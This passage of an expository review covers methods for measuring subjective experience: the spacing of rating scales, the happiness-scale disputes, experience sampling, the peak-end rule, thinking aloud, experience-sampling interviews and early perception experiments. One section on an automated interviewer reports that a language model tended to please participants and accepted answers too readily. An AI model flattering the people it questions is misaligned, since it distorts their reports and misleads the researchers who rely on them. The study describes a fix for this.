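where θ is the person's level and δ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and when the person's level is one unit higher, it is 73%. The version for the chess scale handled scores from 1 to 5 and allowed for the position and the player's rating category. It explained 50.59% of the variation, which Scherbakova and her colleagues took as evidence that the scale measures one thing.

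Their published correlations suggest that a total score may combine two qualities. Originality correlates at 0.93 with violating principles, and correctness correlates at 0.94 with winning economically, but correctness and violating principles correlate at just 0.22. A principal-component analysis of these correlations, a method closely related to factor analysis, gives a first component with 76% of the variance and a second with 21%. The second component contrasts surprising moves with sound ones. It accounts for more variance than a single item, which is a common rule of thumb for keeping a component. Differences between the three positions could have produced some of this pattern.

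The paper is also inconsistent about the scale's reliability. The abstract gives 0.83 for items and 0.93 for players, but the results table reverses these figures, and the published item difficulties and standard errors fit the table. Even with a reliability of 0.83 for players, the scale distinguishes between them fairly well.

Experts scored highest, but unrated players and beginners scored above intermediates. Scherbakova and her colleagues suggest that intermediates may be constrained by the strategies they have learned. Chance could also explain this result, since there were only eight beginners and two intermediate groups of ten. Each position had one best creative solution, which the judges saw before scoring, so a high score may mean mainly that a player found the right move. The second position could not distinguish between the 17 experts, who all received the maximum on every quality.

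### What a seven means

A student who rates her nervousness 5 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday has reported only that Tuesday was worse, because the steps on a rating scale may be unequal. Statisticians call a scale ordinal if its numbers give only an order, and interval if equal steps in the numbers correspond to equal differences in the thing measured.

Averaging assumes equal steps, and with unequal steps the average can give a different answer. Suppose that two groups rate their nerves as 1 ("not nervous"), 2 ("somewhat nervous") or 3 ("very nervous"):

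| | Share at 1 | Share at 2 | Share at 3 | Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | Average with labels 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Group B | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The labels 0, 1 and 5 keep the answers in the same order but make the step from "somewhat" to "very nervous" four times as large as the step before it. Group B had the higher average with the first labels, but with these Group A does.

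The reason is that an average depends on the size of each step and the share of people above it. Let g₁ be the step from the lowest answer to the middle one and g₂ the step from the middle to the highest. Everybody in Group B is above the first step, compared with half of Group A. But only 10% of Group B are above the second step, compared with half of Group A. So

average of B − average of A = 0.5g₁ − 0.4g₂

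Group B is ahead if the steps are equal, but Group A is ahead if the second step is more than 1.25 times the first.

If one group has at least as large a share of answers above every point on a scale as another group, no recoding that keeps the order of the answers can put its average below the other's. For example, if 90% of one group answer above the first point on a three-point scale and 40% above the second, compared with 80% and 30% of another group, the first group's average stays higher however the points are spaced. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Researchers can check for it in any table of answers before calculating an average.

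### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have collected ratings of happiness and life satisfaction for more than fifty years, and governments now use them in policy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that such ratings can almost never show that one group is happier on average than another.

Besides the recoding argument, Bond and Lang (2018) argue that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". One person may say "pretty happy" when almost miserable and another when almost elated, so even two groups with identical answers might differ in happiness. Without an assumption about how people are spread within each category, a researcher can rank two groups only if nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer,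 nobody in the other group gives the highest, and the share of the happier group giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. In an empirical appendix, they examined nine prominent findings about happiness, including those on income, age, marriage and disability, and found no case that met these conditions.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, within each group. The ranking of two groups then holds under any rescaling if the groups have exactly the same spread. If their spreads differ, a researcher can reverse the ranking by stretching the scale at one end. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch) stretches the top, and a group with average μ and standard deviation σ then has the average

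e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A wider spread now raises the average. Suppose one group has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The second group ranks higher once c exceeds 2(0.6 − 0.5) / (1.2² − 1²), or about 0.45.

Stretching the scale had large effects on results from real data. When Bond and Lang ranked 59 countries by happiness, Nigeria came first with the top of the scale stretched and last with the bottom stretched. They also repeated a well-known calculation of how many percentage points of inflation would lower average happiness as much as one percentage point of unemployment. The answer was 1.73 with the bell curve, 1 with a mild stretch at the top, and about 2 with the same stretch at the bottom.

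Choosing a scale partly means choosing whose happiness counts most. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the least happy people, who are more likely to be out of work, so unemployment appears to reduce happiness more. Bond and Lang used the skew of American income and wealth as a reference for how far to stretch. This shows that their rescaled distributions are no more extreme than some familiar ones, but it gives no particular reason to think that happiness is distributed like money.

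Fabian et al. (2024) point out that treating ratings as equal steps often rests on assumptions closely related to those of statistical models that use only the ratings' order. Earlier researchers found it reassuring that the two methods gave much the same results, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

One reply to Bond and Lang is to compare medians instead of means. The median person is the one in the middle when everyone lines up from least to most happy, and rescaling does not change anyone's place in the line. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) develops this approach. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that many existing estimates can stand if researchers read them as medians, because the mean and median of a bell curve are the same. This works for questions about the typical person. But the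 median does not change if the unhappiest tenth of a population becomes much more miserable, and policymakers may care more about that group than about the person in the middle.

Other researchers accept that unequal steps could cause trouble and try to measure how unequal they are. Kaiser and Oswald's work on ratings and later actions, such as quitting a job, suggests that the steps are fairly even. For *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so as not to suggest equal spacing.

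Kaiser and Lepinteur scored how unevenly each person spaced the steps of the scale, using the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means all the steps are equal, and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. The average in their preferred analysis was 0.17, and very few people scored above 0.5. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal.

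These answers are themselves introspective reports, since people were describing how they had used a scale a few minutes earlier. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the heights they gave in ordinary units. This comparison put the unevenness at about 0.14. The height test doesn't depend on people knowing how they use the scale, but it assumes that they use numbers the same way for height and life satisfaction.

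They then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. Each estimate describes how a wellbeing rating varied with something such as income or marriage. If any order-preserving recoding is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, for example from a positive association with wellbeing to a negative one. With recodings no more uneven than 0.15 to 0.20, the figure falls to about 25%. Almost none of the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level changed sign under these milder recodings. The 0.15 to 0.20 limit is an average, and many individuals were further from equal steps.

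On the same measure, the 0, 1, 5 recoding of the exam groups scores 0.6, far more uneven than most people's use of the scale. But a recoding that scores only 0.11 is enough to make the two groups tie, so their ranking is fragile even by this standard.

Results that compare the size of two effects are more vulnerable to uneven steps on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur used American survey data to estimate how much extra income would offset the lower life satisfaction that goes with unemployment. For someone on the median income of $54,000, the estimate was about $226,000 a year if the steps were equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if they were plausibly uneven. A government could fairly conclude from such data that unemployment goes with lower life satisfaction, but it should not rely on a precise figure for the income needed to offset it.

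### When two people use the same scale differently

Uneven steps between answers would matter less if everyone had the same ones. But Bond and Lang tested whether groups used the answer categories in the same way, wherever the data allowed, and rejected that hypothesis in every case. Their tests assumed some version of the bell curve, so the rejections could instead mean that this assumption was wrong.

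Some differences in ratings come from rounding. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few of the numbers on a life-satisfaction scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. This rounding biases estimates of how education and income relate to satisfaction, and may help explain why education has appeared to add little or no satisfaction after adjusting for income.

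Anchoring vignettes are one remedy. Everyone rates the same fictional people as well as themselves, so researchers can see how each person uses the numbers. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their exam nerves 7 out of 10. They also read about Maria, who slept badly before her exam and felt sick on the way there but could still concentrate. Anna rates Maria's nerves 5, lower than her own, and Ben rates them 9, higher than his own, so Anna appears to be the more nervous of the two.

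This works only if Anna and Ben imagine Maria's nerves in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023) that the economist Angus Deaton and others doubt that people do. One reader may have more empathy than another, or may fill in missing details from their own life. A study of life satisfaction, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), told people to rate each character from that character's point of view. The instruction may reduce the problem, but researchers can't easily check whether everyone followed it.

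Benjamin and his colleagues added questions that required less imagination. They asked 3,358 online workers in the United States to rate, for example, how dark a circle was on a scale from 0 to 100, and they assumed that everyone saw much the same darkness. They described each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a shift that moves all the ratings up or down and a stretch that spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose the average respondent rates a pale circle 30 and a dark one 70, while Ben rates them 40 and 60. Ben's ratings equal 25 plus half the average person's, so his 70 for happiness would correspond to an average person's 90.

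Estimates for one person are noisy, so Benjamin and his colleagues corrected group results instead. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. After they allowed for both differences in how people use the scale and random error in the answers, estimated inequality in wellbeing fell by more than half.

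They also tested the correction on questions with answers in ordinary units. After the correction, people's ratings of their own height on the 0 to 100 scale more closely matched the height they reported in standard units. This is good evidence that the circles reveal something about how people use numbers in general, but weaker evidence that the correction works for feelings, because people may use the scale one way for circles and another for their own unease. Benjamin and his colleagues estimate that general habits account for only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use.

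Kaiser (2026), commenting on this work, thinks the small effect of the corrections on most results would be good news if it holds more widely, but researchers don't yet know whether it does in other countries or in ordinary surveys. Kaiser also points out difficulties besides differences in scale use. For example, to compare a treatment that saves lives with one that improves them, researchers would need to know where on the scale a life goes from bad to good, and they can't learn that from calibration questions about circles.

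## Collecting reports through ratings, thinking aloud and interviews

Even someone who uses a rating scale consistently may give different answers depending on when and how a researcher asks. A researcher studying exam nerves could message students at random moments in the two weeks before the exam, ask them a month later how nervous they had been, have them think aloud while they revise, or interview each of them for an hour about a single second of their experience. The students might describe their nerves differently each time, even if they were always honest.

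### Rating experience as it happens

Researchers who use experience sampling prompt people at random moments, now usually by phone, to answer a few fixed questions about what they are experiencing. The timing has to be random because people who chose their own moments would probably respond when something notable had happened. With enough answers, researchers can estimate how nervous a student was on average and whether that nervousness rose in the evening or fell in company.

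*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of this kind with later memories. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland answered four or five prompts a day, rating from 1 to 6 how happy they were or had been in the past hour. They gave 131,575 sets of answers. Afterwards everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Some also rated "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy", and others estimated what their own average answer to the prompts had been.

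On average, people remembered more happiness than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also remembered more anxiety, by 1.2 standard deviations when asked about the past four weeks and by 0.67 when asked to estimate their average answer. Scharbert and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate both positive and negative feelings. Part of the gap might arise because the prompts stopped at 6 or 6.30 p.m. and people's evenings may differ from their days. But that can't explain why people misjudged the average of their own answers.

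Experience sampling has weaknesses too. In the largest group, participants gave about 66 usable answers each out of roughly 112 prompts. If people ignore their phones when they are most upset, the average will make them look calmer than they were. The questions are also the same every time, so a student who dreads her mother's reaction to the results and is hardly thinking about the exam itself can only record a 6 for nerves.

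### How memory changes a rating

Some errors of memory follow a pattern. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water. In one trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating at 60 seconds was almost the same in the two trials, 8.4 and 8.3. In the longer trial, it fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which were still unpleasant.

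The students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Although the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, 22 of the 32 chose it. On average they also judged, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall. Most of them knew it had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge when they chose.

Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule, that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In an earlier experiment, Carol Varey and Kahneman had shown people discomfort ratings supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People judged the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The first sequence has a higher total, 19 compared with 15, but a lower average of its worst and last ratings,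 6 compared with 8.

The rule also accounts for the students who did not follow the majority. Eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so the two trials had much the same peak and end for them. Six of the eleven chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, doctors left the tip of the camera in place for a short time at the end of the procedure for half the patients. *Memories of colonoscopy* reports that these patients had less painful final moments and rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 among the others. The difference is small, but the patients who gave the lower rating had the longer procedure.

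A researcher who wants to know how much a procedure hurt should therefore ask during the procedure. A later rating is better evidence of what the person will do next. In the cold-water experiment, students' choices correlated 0.80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort, but they made the comparisons after choosing, and some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

It is harder to say how much the peak-end rule distorts memories of ordinary life. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. The length of the experience had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the later judgement about as well. In a happy month, the best day and the last day are usually happy too, so a high correlation with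 the peak and end does not prove that people give those moments too much weight.

Scharbert and colleagues separated the two possibilities by starting with the average and then adding each person's best and last moments. For "In general, I feel happy", the average alone explained 46% of the variation between people, and adding the best and last moments raised this to 48%. When people estimated their own average answer, those moments added almost nothing. The effect was larger in the cold-water experiment because Kahneman and colleagues had designed the trials so that the one with more total pain had the less painful ending, and such a clear conflict seldom occurs in a month of ordinary life.

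### How answer options change answers

Researchers often ask people how frequently something happened, for example "How often did you feel nervous last month?" Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, explains that people rarely answer by counting each occasion from memory. Unless the event was rare and important, they recall a few instances and estimate the rest. In one experiment he describes, people reported eating out an average of 20.5 times in three months when the question covered all restaurants, and 26 times when asked separately about Chinese, Greek, Italian and other kinds. People asked only about the previous month reported an average of 13.7 visits, far more than a third of either total. Survey researchers tend to assume that the higher figure is closer to the truth because people forget things, but nobody had counted the actual meals.

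People who are estimating an answer take clues from the options they are given. *Response scales* describes an experiment in which German adults reported how much television they watched each day. One set of options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". About 16% of those given the first set reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of those given the second. The respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the list described an ordinary person and placed themselves in relation to it.

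Alternatively, people may have known how much they watched but did not want to pick an extreme answer. *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on frequency reports* describes three experiments with 372 students, on watching television and drinking beer, that favoured the first explanation because the options had more influence when people could remember fewer specific occasions. Toepoel, Vis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a representative web survey, where the options affected questions that required an estimate more than questions people could answer from memory.

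Answer options can also change what people think the question means. If the options for "How often did you feel nervous?" run from "less than once a year" to "more than once a month", a student might decide that the researcher means something close to panic. If they run up to "several times a day", she might include mild nerves before a seminar. She would then be reporting on a different experience, and statistically correcting for how she uses numbers would not recover the one the researcher meant.

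The numbers printed beside a rating scale can change people's answers. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults to rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but when it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose a number in the equivalent range, −5 to 0. People probably took 0 at the bottom of the scale to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure.

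Experience sampling avoids much of the error that comes from estimating past experience, because people describe the present moment. But someone who rates their mood from −3 to +3 is still answering a slightly different question from someone who rates it from 1 to 7, and repeating the rating forty times doesn't remove the difference.

### Thinking aloud

A rating measures the strength of a state but reveals little about what the person was thinking. To find out, a researcher can ask people to say whatever they are thinking while they work on a task. The experimenter usually gives them a practice problem, then speaks only to say "keep talking" if they fall silent. Coders then sort the remarks in the transcript, known as a think-aloud protocol, into categories. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot used the method in the 1940s to study chess players.

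Thinking aloud may change the thinking it is meant to report. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when to expect this. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which is held briefly in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head might think "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". Those thoughts are already in words, so saying them aloud adds almost nothing. Someone who instead pictures a rectangle divided into two parts has to find words for the picture. That takes time, but the model predicts that the picture and the steps that follow will stay the same.

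The prediction changes if the experimenter asks why the person split 17 into 10 and 7. The person may never have thought about the reason, and producing one introduces thoughts they would not otherwise have had. Asking for a particular kind of remark, such as a comment on every decision, has the same effect. According to Ericsson and Simon, speaking affects the course of thought only when people have to report something they would not otherwise have attended to.

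Mark Fox, Ericsson and Roy Best tested this prediction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working on a task and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

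Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the finding fits it well, because he and Simon had predicted both that thinking aloud would be harmless and that explaining would not be. The slowing matters in some studies, such as when a chess player has five seconds to judge a position and talking would use up much of that time.

An average effect near zero can also hide effects in particular groups or tasks. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. Jonathan Schooler and his colleagues reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the answer tends to come suddenly. Researchers who use the method on an unusual task or group should therefore include people who work in silence for comparison.

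That comparison can show that speaking left the scores unchanged, but the transcript may still be incomplete. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, it will leave out anything people do without attending to it. A fluent reader who thinks aloud will not mention recognising the letters, and a strong chess player may name a good move without saying where it came from.

Thinking aloud is most useful for finding out how people reached an answer. Some psychologists measure how reflective people are with trick questions, assuming that those who answer correctly stopped to think and those who give the tempting wrong answer did not. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, people thought aloud while taking a verbal test of this kind. Most of the correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong ones did not, but there were exceptions both ways. The score is therefore a good measure of reflection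 across a group, but a single answer is less certain evidence of it. Thinking aloud did not affect how well people did on the test.

Asking people about their methods afterwards is riskier. Ericsson recounts in *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought* that in the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet came to doubt experts' descriptions of their own skill, because some experts contradicted others. In the few cases where researchers could watch an expert work, the strategy they saw did not always match the one the expert had described.

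A person can also think aloud with no task at all. Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, asked 111 students to spend 15 minutes saying whatever came to mind and 15 minutes letting their thoughts wander in silence. Half spoke first. Afterwards the students answered questions about 21 qualities of their thoughts, such as how goal-directed or creative they were, and about 18 possible topics. Only three qualities differed between the sessions: private thoughts, moments when the mind went blank, and how difficult the session was. The only topic that differed was partners, love and sex. A second study, with 102 people, again found no difference in how often people changed the subject or noticed themselves doing so.

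Chance alone would produce about two differences in 39 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, so four is not many. Two of the four concern private matters, though, which people might censor in front of a listener. The silent sessions left no transcript, so Garg and colleagues had to compare the two conditions using what the students said afterwards about their own thoughts. Speaking could have changed those thoughts in ways the students did not notice or remember.

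### Interviewing people about a single moment

Hurlburt's Descriptive Experience Sampling combines the random timing of experience sampling with a long interview. Its main steps are as follows:

1. The participant carries a beeper that sounds at random during ordinary life.
2. When it sounds, the participant attends to whatever was in their experience at that moment and jots down brief notes.
3. After about six beeps, on the same day or the next, a trained interviewer asks about each moment in turn.
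4. The participant repeats the process over several days and gets better at describing a moment without explaining it or drifting into what happened later.

The interviewer tries not to assume anything about what the person experienced, including that they experienced anything. Suppose that a student was sitting on a bus when the beeper sounded, and her note reads "nervous about exam". A leading question would be:

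> How nervous were you feeling when the beep sounded?

It presupposes a feeling and invites her to say how strong it was. A non-leading question about the same moment would be:

> What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?

She might now say that she was noticing the cold window against her head and thought of the exam only when she reached for her notebook. Or she might say that her stomach was tight and she was silently repeating a date she needed to remember. In either case, she would probably have answered the leading question with a number.

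Hurlburt and his colleagues have used such interviews to describe several common forms of experience, including inner speech, inner images and what they call unsymbolized thinking, which is having a definite thought without words or images. Unsymbolized thinking is close to the imageless thought that psychologists argued over before the First World War. The interviews can reveal features of experience that a researcher would not have thought to put on a questionnaire. But few people are trained to conduct them, and studies rarely have more than ten participants, so the results are a poor guide to how common any form of experience is in the population.

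Hurlburt sees the repeated days of interviews as practice at a skill, like learning to hear the separate instruments in an orchestra. But participants may be learning which descriptions satisfy the interviewer. Their answers would become more precise and consistent in either case, so improvement alone does not show which is happening.

### The dispute over Melanie

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel together interviewed a woman known as Melanie about the moments picked out by a beeper she carried. They published the interviews, along with their arguments about them, in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007).

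Hurlburt thought Melanie's descriptions were broadly believable once they had held up under careful questioning. He thinks people are mostly wrong when they generalize about their experience, as in "I always think in words", but are much more accurate about one concrete moment. He also gives little weight to reports from a participant's first day, because the participant has not yet learned what the interviewer is asking for.

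Schwitzgebel thought Melanie was sincere but could be mistaken. Hours had passed between the beep and the interview, and she might have filled the gaps in her memory with her own beliefs about how minds work. She might also have picked up on what the interviewers seemed to expect. He saw no reason to think a confident, detailed answer was more accurate than a vague one, since people can give confident, detailed accounts of things they have invented.

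The beeper answers one of the standard objections to introspection. Schwitzgebel has written that when he reflects on an aspect of an experience, "it alters and grows". Melanie had no warning, so whatever she was experiencing when the beep came had happened before she began to observe it. But she had to rely on memory, first for the second or two before she made her notes and then for the hours before the interview. James's reply to Comte's objection to introspection also relied on memory.

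The transcripts can settle some of the dispute, because readers can see whether a question was leading and whether Melanie contradicted herself. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the two men had no independent evidence about what she had experienced. A prediction that could fail, like the one Hurlburt made about Fran and the ambiguous pictures, would help, but few descriptions of everyday moments, such as one on a bus, lead to a testable prediction.

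### Reliving an experience

Some researchers think beepers are the wrong tool for experiences that pass quickly. In a micro-phenomenological interview, which grew out of the work of the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch, the interviewer helps someone relive a specific past event, such as the moment they solved a problem, and describe how it unfolded. Tewes (2023) reports in *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* that practitioners of this method reject both beepers and think-aloud protocols. Claire Petitmengin, a leading practitioner, argues that remembering something or solving a mathematical problem is too fast and complex to observe properly as it happens. People therefore have to go back over the event repeatedly, and each time they may notice something they had missed.

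The interviewer often repeats what the person has said and asks them to check it. If the person mentions a colour, the interviewer might ask whether "that colour" is blurred or clear, still or changing. When the person starts to explain or judge the experience, the interviewer steers them back to describing it. The interviewer also pays attention to gestures, eye movements and tone of voice, since a person may show with a hand what they have not yet put into words.

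The main objection is that the person is describing a memory, which may be wrong. Practitioners reply with an idea that the philosopher Edmund Husserl called retention. Someone listening to a melody still has the last few notes in mind while hearing the present one. Vermersch thought that retentions do not disappear and that a skilled interviewer can reawaken them in great detail, even long afterwards. On this account, the person is back in touch with the experience and not just recalling facts about it.

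The melody example supports this claim only over a few seconds. Recovering the detail of an experience days later depends on memory, and the feeling of reliving an event doesn't show that the memory is accurate, because people can have that feeling about events they remember wrongly. Repeated questions make errors more likely if the person feels obliged to answer. Someone asked whether a colour was blurred or clear might choose one despite having no idea. By Hurlburt's standards the question is also leading, since it assumes that the colour was one or the other.

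Tewes accepts that the interviews are fallible, and notes that practitioners designed their procedure partly in response to Nisbett and Wilson's work on people's mistaken explanations of their choices. He also thinks that the interviewer deals with the experience itself as well as the words, a position that Piccinini's account of public methods was meant to avoid. Whoever is right, interviews can be used to study events that a random beep would almost never catch. For example, a researcher might wait years for a beep to coincide with the moment a chess player sees a winning combination.

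### An automated interviewer

Descriptive Experience Sampling has few trained interviewers, which limits what researchers can do with it. In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (July 2026), Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, including Hurlburt, described an attempt to automate the interview with a large language model. They first instructed the model to read Hurlburt's transcripts and interview in his style. This did not work. The model drifted away from the moment of the beep, overlooked unclear descriptions and accepted answers too readily. It also tended to please the participants, whereas Hurlburt's method requires the interviewer to withhold agreement.

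Carmon and colleagues then wrote down the judgements that an expert makes before asking each question. In the new version, the model assesses every description on eleven quality dimensions. Three concern the moment, such as whether the person has separated what was present at the beep from what came to mind afterwards. The other eight concern the description, including whether the person has given concrete details, whether a figure of speech is meant literally, and whether the person noticed something directly or inferred it. The model chooses a descriptive category for each dimension instead of making up a score, then asks about one of the weak points.

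The model also keeps a record of what was in the experience, what was not, and what remains uncertain. New information is marked uncertain by default. If the student on the bus says "I was thinking about my exam", the model does not record a thought about the exam as established, however sure she sounds, because "thinking" might refer to words, an image or a feeling, and might have started after the beep. Until she has identified the moment, the model treats everything she says about its content as provisional. It asks one question at a time, offers no praise and accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

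The team replayed participants' side of old interviews, compared the model's choices with the human interviewer's, and revised the system where they differed. Hurlburt reviewed some of the new transcripts. The system also interviewed researchers, as well as other language models playing participants. Tests with simulated participants can reveal faults in the questioning, but they can't show whether the questions help a person describe an experience accurately.

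Nobody has yet systematically compared the interviews conducted by Carmon and colleagues' system with those of expert interviewers. They say this comparison is the next step, and that their system reflects one practitioner's style. The system accepts only words, so it may suit articulate people best, whereas a human interviewer can also accept a drawing.

Even a close match with Hurlburt's own interviews would show only that the system carries out his method faithfully. Schwitzgebel's objections to Melanie's reports would apply equally to the reports it collects. But an automated interviewer would make some of those objections easier to test. It can question people immediately after the beep, so researchers could randomly assign some participants to an immediate interview and others to one the next day, and compare the descriptions. They could also ask some participants leading questions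 and others neutral ones, with far more participants than human interviewers could manage.

### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method depends on what the researcher wants to know, and a study can combine several. For example, a researcher might interview ten students to find out what exam nerves are like, then write rating questions for a thousand students to answer.

| Research question | Method | Main risk |
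|---|---|---|
| How nervous are students from day to day before an exam? | Experience sampling | People skip prompts, and the fixed questions miss what they did not ask about |
| Which of two painful treatments would patients choose to repeat? | A rating or comparison afterwards | Patients give little weight to how long the pain lasted |
| How often did something happen over the past year? | A recall question with an open answer | People estimate instead of counting |
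| What steps do people take to solve a problem? | Thinking aloud, with a silent group for comparison | Fast or automatic steps are missing, and people work more slowly |
| What forms does one person's everyday experience take? | Descriptive Experience Sampling | Memory fades before the interview, and training may shape the answers |
| What was it like when the solution to a problem came to mind? | A micro-phenomenological interview | Repeated questions may lead people to supply details they don't remember |

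## Checking reports of what people saw

When a student says her stomach was tight as the beeper sounded, an interviewer has nothing to check her description against. In a vision laboratory, the experimenter decides whether a square appears on the screen and for how many thousandths of a second, so researchers can compare hundreds of answers with what was shown. This makes perception the easiest kind of experience to study. The comparison is limited because, as Titchener pointed out to his critics, a person can be wrong about the screen but right about how it looked. But researchers can still use it to measure how much information people took in and how readily they say they saw something.

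### Correct guesses about pressures that felt the same

Psychologists who followed Fechner assumed that two stimuli could differ by too little for anyone to notice. If so, a person asked which was stronger should be wrong as often as right. Charles Sanders Peirce, who taught logic at Johns Hopkins University, and Joseph Jastrow, a doctoral student there, tested this in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). They used pressure on a fingertip, and each served as the other's subject.

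The subject held a finger against the beam of a modified post-office scale with a kilogram in its pan. The experimenter either added a small weight and then removed it, or began with the small weight in place, removed it and put it back. The subject had to say which had happened. A shuffled pack of playing cards set the order, and a screen hid the experimenter's hands. The subject also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3. A 3 meant as much confidence as anyone would have about such sensations, and a 0 meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all". These were the results with added weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams:

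| Confidence | Peirce's judgements | Share correct | Jastrow's judgements | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 706 | 62% | 1,123 | 70% |
| 1 | 282 | 82% | 594 | 84% |
| 2 | 102 | 90% | 196 | 94% |
| 3 | 35 | 97% | 62 | 97% |

If a rating of 0 had meant pure guessing, about half of those answers would have been wrong. Peirce would then have made about 353 errors in his 706 guesses, with a standard deviation of 13, but he made 270. Peirce and Jastrow noticed that Jastrow had slipped into counting how many trials of each kind had gone by in his later sessions, which may have helped him a little. They mention no such habit in Peirce.

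Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, rebuilt the scale and repeated the experiment on themselves in 600 trials. When they felt they were merely guessing, they too were right well over half the time, though they did not run a significance test.

Psychologists often cite the 1885 experiment as early evidence of unconscious perception, but Peirce and Jastrow described it more cautiously. A rating of 0 meant that the subject had noticed no preference when attending as closely as was convenient. They thought the subject had probably overlooked a faint sensation. The review *New methods, old questions* explains that whether the perception counts as unconscious depends on the rule a researcher adopts. Under an objective threshold, a person who does better than chance was aware of the stimulus, so Peirce was aware of the pressures he rated 0. Under a subjective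 threshold, a person who reports no awareness had none, so Peirce perceived those pressures unconsciously. More trials with the scale would not show which rule is right.

In the same experiment, when Jastrow moved to smaller weights of 5, 10 and 20 grams, the share of his answers that he rated above 0 fell from 43% to 7%, although his judgement had improved. Peirce and Jastrow thought this was because he no longer had the 60-gram difference in his memory for comparison, so a sensation he would once have rated 1 now seemed to deserve a 0. In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen used this kind of problem to criticise research into unconscious perception in general. He argued that reports of seeing nothing might reflect only how much evidence a person wanted before saying yes, as Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) recount in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*.

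### Separating sensitivity from caution

Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 book, lets researchers measure that caution. In the theory, each trial produces an internal signal of some strength. Because the senses are noisy, there is some signal even when the screen is blank. Over many blank trials, the strengths form a bell curve. A faint flash adds to the signal, so the strengths on flash trials form a second bell curve further up the scale. The two curves overlap, so the signal on a blank trial can sometimes be stronger than the signal on a flash trial.

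The observer says "yes" whenever the signal is stronger than a cut-off called the response criterion. A "yes" on a flash trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a blank trial is a false alarm. Researchers need only the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, to work out how far apart the curves are and where the criterion lies.

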